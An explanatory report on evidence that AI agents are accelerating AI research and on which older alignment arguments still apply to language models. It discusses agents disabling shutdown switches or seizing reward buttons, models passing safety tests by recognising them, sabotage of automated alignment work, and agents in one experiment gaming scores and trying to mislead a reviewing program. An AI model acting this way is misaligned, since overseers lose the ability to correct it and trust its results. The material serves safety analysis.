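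Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

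A model can beat people at moments when they chose badly and still not have better judgement overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence that the models' judgement is getting better, but not strong evidence, because there were only 129 cases and a Claude model was the judge.

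### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. These totals count running time, so an agent that spends four hours repeating a failed step still adds half a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

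In January, researchers used agents mainly for code. By August, they also relied heavily on agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small part of what agents wrote, so people were still deciding which research to do.

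Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as measured by a software classifier, generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In October, OpenAI put the success rate for such tasks at 35 per cent. If more than half of the successes still needed intervention, agents completed fewer than 18 per cent of these tasks without help.

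Naam used OpenAI's internal success rates to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task agents can handle at work. He may well be right, but success rates are a poor guide to whether research is speeding up, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The rate can stay flat as agents become more useful if researchers give them harder tasks, and it can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to stop making hopeless requests. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person, which corrects for length but not for other kinds of difficulty. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

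### A research paper by an agent

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of an agent doing research. The team gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the originals to review the results as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems.

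One paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become unreliable when new data differ systematically from the data they were given, for example because the patients come from another city. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to design a detector for such differences. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for specialised chips, and access to the web.

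| Stage | What people did | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | They chose it and gave no hints about promising approaches | It reviewed the literature and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas |
| Exploration | They set the deadline and the budgets | It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours |
| Experiments | They patched a bug in the software that ran the agent | It ran the experiments, repaired four rented machines that kept crashing, and caught an error in its own statistics |
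| Writing | They extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable version | It wrote the paper and revised it through ten rounds of AI review |
| Verdict | The reviewer gave it 1 out of 6, a strong reject | Its own final review was a weak reject, and it stopped with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent |

The agent went wrong early. It had tested a few signals from inside the model, mostly on data it had artificially altered, and none worked well. It then argued that no such signal could work and spent the remaining days defending that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called that inference "a huge leap". The AI reviewers had pointed out the same flaw, but the agent added caveats instead of looking for a seventh approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure.

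The other agent studied the characters that language models adopt, and its paper scored 2 out of 6. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One result interested the reviewers. Training a model only on a misaligned style of writing did not make it broadly misaligned, whereas the training on insecure code that Marks and colleagues reviewed did.

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The collaborators' forecasts about the research itself were more accurate. They gave a median probability of 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

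A weak model or poor supporting software might explain the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the first task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding software. The model did better, finding a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally, but again made no novel contribution. It also used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several of the study's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest models. Even so, the agent missed the point of ten consecutive reviews, and a friendlier reviewer would not have fixed that. The study leaves open how much AI progress depends on research of this kind and how much comes from improving a known score, which agents do well.

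Anthropic believes most progress is of the second sort. In its account, major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic agrees with Lambert about what models can do but disagrees about how far it will take them.

### Whether overall progress has sped up

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. Nearly all of that evidence was information companies had chosen to release. METR has since had much better access, working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November 2026, it published its estimate of how much AI was accelerating the company's work.

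ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR found that capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research, though not with full confidence.

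When a company's progress doubles in pace, AI may have caused only part of the increase, with more chips or staff causing the rest. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. If AI caused 6 of the extra 10 points, the company would have gained 14 without it, so AI made progress 1.4 times as fast. AI would have doubled the pace only if it had caused all 10. On METR's central estimate, AI makes progress between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. An earlier estimate in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 is in the same range, at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times according to thezvi.

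This is much smaller than 8 times as much code, 4 times as much output or a program that runs 52 times as fast, but it is still large. At twice the pace, a company makes two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that many of the removed findings had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought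 it hard to say exactly how much.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

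METR's result and the rejected papers are compatible. An agent that cannot choose a good research direction can still take over the programming, repairs and monitoring that fill most of a researcher's week. In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. How much AI can speed up research depends on whether models improve across the whole job. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report on the economics of recursive self-improvement, in which Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute separate "broad" capabilities from "narrow" ones and consider what would happen if AI sped up only the narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues also call for more data on where models are still weaker than human researchers.

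Computing power may become the tighter limit on progress. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its newest class of models for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to training experiments with those models fell by 59 per cent. Growth in experiments with other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. If researchers can fill spare chips that quickly, they probably have more experiments waiting than they have chips to run. Agents that write code faster would then mostly add to the experiments waiting, unless they also helped researchers choose better experiments or design ones that need less computing power.

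### Self-improvement without people

Some narrow forms of self-improvement already run without people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests. Kirgis and colleagues include it in a survey of such experiments. It is named after a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, but uses test scores in place of proofs. The agents rewrite the software around a language model, while people supply the tests and parts of the search procedure stay fixed.

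Training a new model involves far more human work. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This fits Willison's definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build another model, but researchers still did part of the work. Kirgis and colleagues also note that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

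| Claim | Evidence up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent can improve its own software without people | Supported where fixed tests score every version |
| A model can do most of a research task from a short prompt | Supported for part of the work, by companies' own counts; people often have to intervene |
| AI makes overall progress faster | Probably true at Anthropic, by an uncertain amount |
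| A model can take an open research question to a publishable answer alone | Not supported: agents failed at both questions |
| A model can develop a better successor without people | Not reached: Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5 |
| Each gain makes the next one come faster | Not established |

thezvi calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR does think the pace could increase further by default, but according to McCandlish it also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

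The result compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether a rise in pace is the start of a feedback loop or a one-time gain from handing over to AI the work that was easiest to automate. To tell these apart, researchers would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models, allow for the growth in computing power, and check whether AI's contribution keeps rising enough to meet the condition for accelerating feedback.

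## Which safety arguments depended on the scenario

Many arguments about AI safety are older than language models. Some assumed a seed AI or an emulation, and others apply to any sufficiently capable system. Several concern alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Older argument | What it assumes | Scenario it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Intelligence and goals can vary independently | None |
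| Most goals favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | The system chooses actions for their effects | None |
| Human values are too complex to write down | Programmers must state the goal before the AI understands people | Seed AI |
| Emulations should come before other advanced AI | People can influence which comes first | Emulation |
| An AI's goals may change when it rewrites itself | The AI designs its own next version | Seed AI, though one model training another raises a similar problem |
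| Alignment must succeed at the first attempt | Nobody can correct a serious failure | Seed AI, in the strongest version |

### Goals, resources and shutdown

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce, and it applies however the agent got its goal. *Superintelligence 9*, another post from the online reading group, places the thesis at the start of chapter 7 of his book. Soares and Bensinger recall that such arguments were aimed at people who thought advanced AI would naturally be good.

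The thesis applies to the characters in a pretrained model's text and, for an assistant, to the product itself. The experiments with insecure code suggest that training can give the assistant's main character bad goals as well as good ones.

The argument about resources and shutdown needs more premises. It is that systems with very different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as getting money and computing power and staying switched on. For the argument to apply, a system must choose actions for their effects, have goals it has not yet achieved, be able to influence whether people shut it down, and have no stronger reason to leave that decision to them.

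Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, but a 20 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off first, so its chance of success is 76 per cent. If it can disable the switch at a 1 per cent risk of ruining the job, its chance rises to 94 per cent. An agent that cares only about finishing will disable the switch, whatever the job is. One that also counts interfering with the switch as a loss will leave it alone if that loss outweighs the gain of 18 percentage points.

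A pretrained model meets almost none of these conditions, and an assistant without tools can do little to stay switched on. The argument starts to apply to agents, because reinforcement learning rewards them for finishing tasks. It applies more strongly as tasks get longer, because a shutdown is more likely to interrupt a long task and extra resources are more useful for it.

An AI that wants resources does not have to take them by force. The researcher Matthew Barnett expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, which could leave people better off (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). This depends on the AIs still preferring trade to seizure, which is less certain if they become far more capable than everyone they trade with.

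*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use, as image classifiers can be despite making mistakes no person would make. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down chances to gain power.

### Understanding values and adopting them

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. When the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concluded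 that a wish is safe only if it covers the whole of human morality.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 had weakened this part of the case for expecting alignment to be hard. He distinguished between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about those values. He claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard both to get such a function and to make an AI care, but not that they had expected AIs to lack understanding. GPT-4 came close to providing the function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement nearly as good as an average person's. It also generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

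Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would find human judgements hard to predict. He said the complexity of values mattered because developers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but don't address the main obstacle. Soares also remembered the difficulty as making an AI act on human values. Bensinger doubted that good language understanding was major progress unless someone could say how it would make a superintelligence safe.

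The older texts partly support each side. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, which is the difficulty Barnett describes. But in the same passage, the agenda says that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. The abstract of Soares's paper on value learning makes the same point.

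Barnett's best evidence is a page on Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of MIRI's thinking. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of a universe and outputs that universe's true value to people. According to the page, having such a function would probably solve the whole problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

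In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his Outcome Pump parable saying that it is only about how complex human values are, not about AI. The device in the parable has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so it cannot illustrate an AI that misunderstands a request. But the parable begins by describing kinds of genie and ends with what a safe genie would have to share with its user, so readers had good reason to take it as a warning about AI.

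MIRI treated specification as a serious difficulty, as Barnett argues, though his critics are right that it was never the only one. The programmers of a seed AI would have had to fix its goal while it was too primitive to understand people, and by the time it did understand them it might have been able to resist correction. A language model learns human concepts in pretraining, before developers train it to be an assistant, so they can use those concepts in that training. One possible support for the old argument was that an AI would grow from a simple seed with little exposure to humanity. Soares accepted that this does not apply to language models, though he didn't particularly recall anyone relying on it. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early.

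Some of the older work also assumed a particular kind of goal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* considered AIs with an explicit utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every state of affairs. It excluded emulations and agents trained by reinforcement learning, the latter on the grounds that they might never become superintelligent. Developers now train language-model agents with reinforcement learning and don't write utility functions into them.

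The question of adoption remains. One commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Let W be what a model knows, and let K(g | W) be the number of bits needed to pick out a goal g given that knowledge. Suppose g is the intended goal, h is another that earns the same score in training, and training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit. Then

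$$\frac{P(g)}{P(h)} = 2^{K(h \mid W) - K(g \mid W)}$$

If each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces it, a goal h that takes 25 bits is 32 times as likely as the intended goal g, which takes 30. In a model that knows more, g might take only 12 bits and h 7, but h would still be 32 times as likely. GPT-4 is evidence that human values have become easier to specify, but not that they have become easier relative to other goals. Nobody can measure these bit counts in a real network, so the formula cannot show that the intended goal is at a disadvantage.

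In another exchange in the comments, one participant argued that training removes false beliefs because they cause mistakes in many tasks, while a bad goal need not cause any. A critic replied that developers choose what to penalise, and if half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs. This is a good reply for conduct that training covers, but it doesn't help with a model that behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, because that model would get the same rewards as one with good goals.

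Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody can jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules), even without separate filters. Soares suggested a harder test, though he thought it only loosely related to the ability he cared about. Developers would train a model on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to work out for themselves that people should specify the machines' goal indirectly, for example as whatever people would want if they knew more.

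### Whether emulations should come first

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether people should promote brain emulation so that it would arrive before other advanced AI. Supporters expected emulations to be better understood, to have human motives and to take off more slowly. But somebody would probably build other kinds of AI later, so the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulation would reduce the total risk only if it made the second transition safer by more than the risk it added.

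Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI comes first. If emulations come first, suppose their own transition carries a 10 per cent risk and they reduce the later risk from AI to 8 per cent. The total risk is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or about 17 per cent, slightly lower than if AI comes first. If emulations reduce the later risk only to 12 per cent, the total is about 21 per cent, slightly higher than if AI comes first.

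Bostrom also feared that brain research would stop short of emulation. Partial knowledge of the brain might let people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's motives and could be less safe than either alternative. If the attempt at emulation had a 30 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, and neuromorphic AI carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk in the better case above would rise from 17 to 24 per cent.

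It is now largely too late to choose whether brain emulations or highly capable AI comes first. Mapping a human brain would still cost trillions of dollars at current prices, so emulations could come first only if AI development stopped for a long time. Language models did not come from emulation research, but they raise many of the same concerns as neuromorphic AI, because they work without anyone understanding most of their internal processes and without copying a particular person's motives.

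Emulation still has one advantage, because an emulation of a trustworthy person would avoid the dispute over whether an AI has adopted human values. In the comments on Barnett's post, Max H wrote that he would readily accept that a whole brain emulation has values in the way people do, but not that current networks have them. Giving the emulated person great power could still be dangerous, though. And if emulations arrive only after AI has sped up the brain research, they will be too late to help people manage the transition to AI.

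### Keeping goals from one version to the next

A seed AI would rewrite itself many times, so a good goal would have to survive every rewrite. This seems easy in one respect, because an AI that wants to cure diseases would judge a new version of itself by how many diseases that version would cure, and would have a reason to reject one that wanted something else. For the same reason, an AI with a mistaken goal would try to keep it.

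Checking the new version is harder. Suppose an AI accepts a new version of itself only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove this about itself. The AI could therefore approve only versions that reason in a weaker system than its own, and each rewrite would weaken it further. MIRI's researchers spent years looking for a way around this.

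Language-model developers rely on tests instead of proofs, so they don't meet that requirement. Their models' goals also pass to the next generation less directly. A new model gets its goals from its own training, which the old model affects by writing training examples, scoring answers or programming the tests. A mistake there could give the new model a bad goal even if the old one had a good goal and wanted to pass it on. But a fault in the old model need not carry over if people find and replace the data that caused it.

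*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which a plan to have each AI help align the next could fail. The AI might sabotage the research, or it and its human colleagues might fail to find a solution and know they have failed. The paper focuses on the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice. It argues that this is likely because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that even experts would find hard to check.

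### Alignment research by agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on the part of alignment research that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip, and shared the result with the others. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own questions.

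The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which rewards balanced progress. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap scores 0.5, but closing 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other scores 0.3. An automatic check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

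For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In a separate, more informative comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own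 direction.

The experiment closest to one generation training the next used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is close for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score that measured its success, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

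Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. No method in the main results came from a cheating attempt. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on suspected cases, so it might have missed tricks that another copy of the same model treated as acceptable.

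These results don't answer Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already defined each failure and built the tests for it. The agents would have had nothing to improve if a failure had been unknown. People's account of good behaviour passed from one model to the next through benchmarks and audits, and it was only as complete as those tests.

### One attempt or many

In the seed-AI scenario, developers get only one attempt at choosing a goal, because the program is beyond their control within weeks or hours. Language-model developers have had many attempts. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Failures also help people test later models. Researchers could build benchmarks for deception and sycophancy partly because earlier models had shown both.

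Correction works only if people notice the failure, can still act afterwards, and find a remedy that keeps working in more capable models. Noticing may become harder if models can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that a model without one always passes a safety test. If a model with the goal passes each test 30 per cent of the time, five passes in a row reduce the chance that the model has the goal to about 0.03 per cent. If it can recognise tests and passes each one 99 per cent of the time, five passes reduce the chance only to about 9.6 per cent.

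A safety measure may also stop working when an AI becomes more capable. For example, people might train an AI by pressing a button that gives it a reward. While the AI cannot reach the button, behaving well is the best way to get rewards, so it passes every test. Once it can take control of the button, the same desire for rewards gives it a reason to seize it and keep people away from the button.

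Commenters on Barnett's post disagreed about how likely such a break is. One argued that researchers can usually test methods on small models and then on gradually larger ones, so alignment remains ordinary engineering unless large models need fundamentally different methods. Another expected MIRI to answer that ordinary engineering will fail once AIs make plans that people cannot supervise.

The claim that developers get only one attempt is false of the language models released so far. A weaker claim, which doesn't depend on the seed scenario, is that if AIs ever become able to prevent their own correction, some model will be the first that can, and nobody will have tested safety methods on a model with that ability. Earlier attempts will prepare developers better if that model differs little from the one before it, but faster AI research could make the differences between releases larger.

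Chen and colleagues add that alignment may improve more slowly than other abilities, because some failures appear only when an agent works for days, and each test of a remedy also takes days. They showed that their remedies work on models up to 4.7 times larger, but did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
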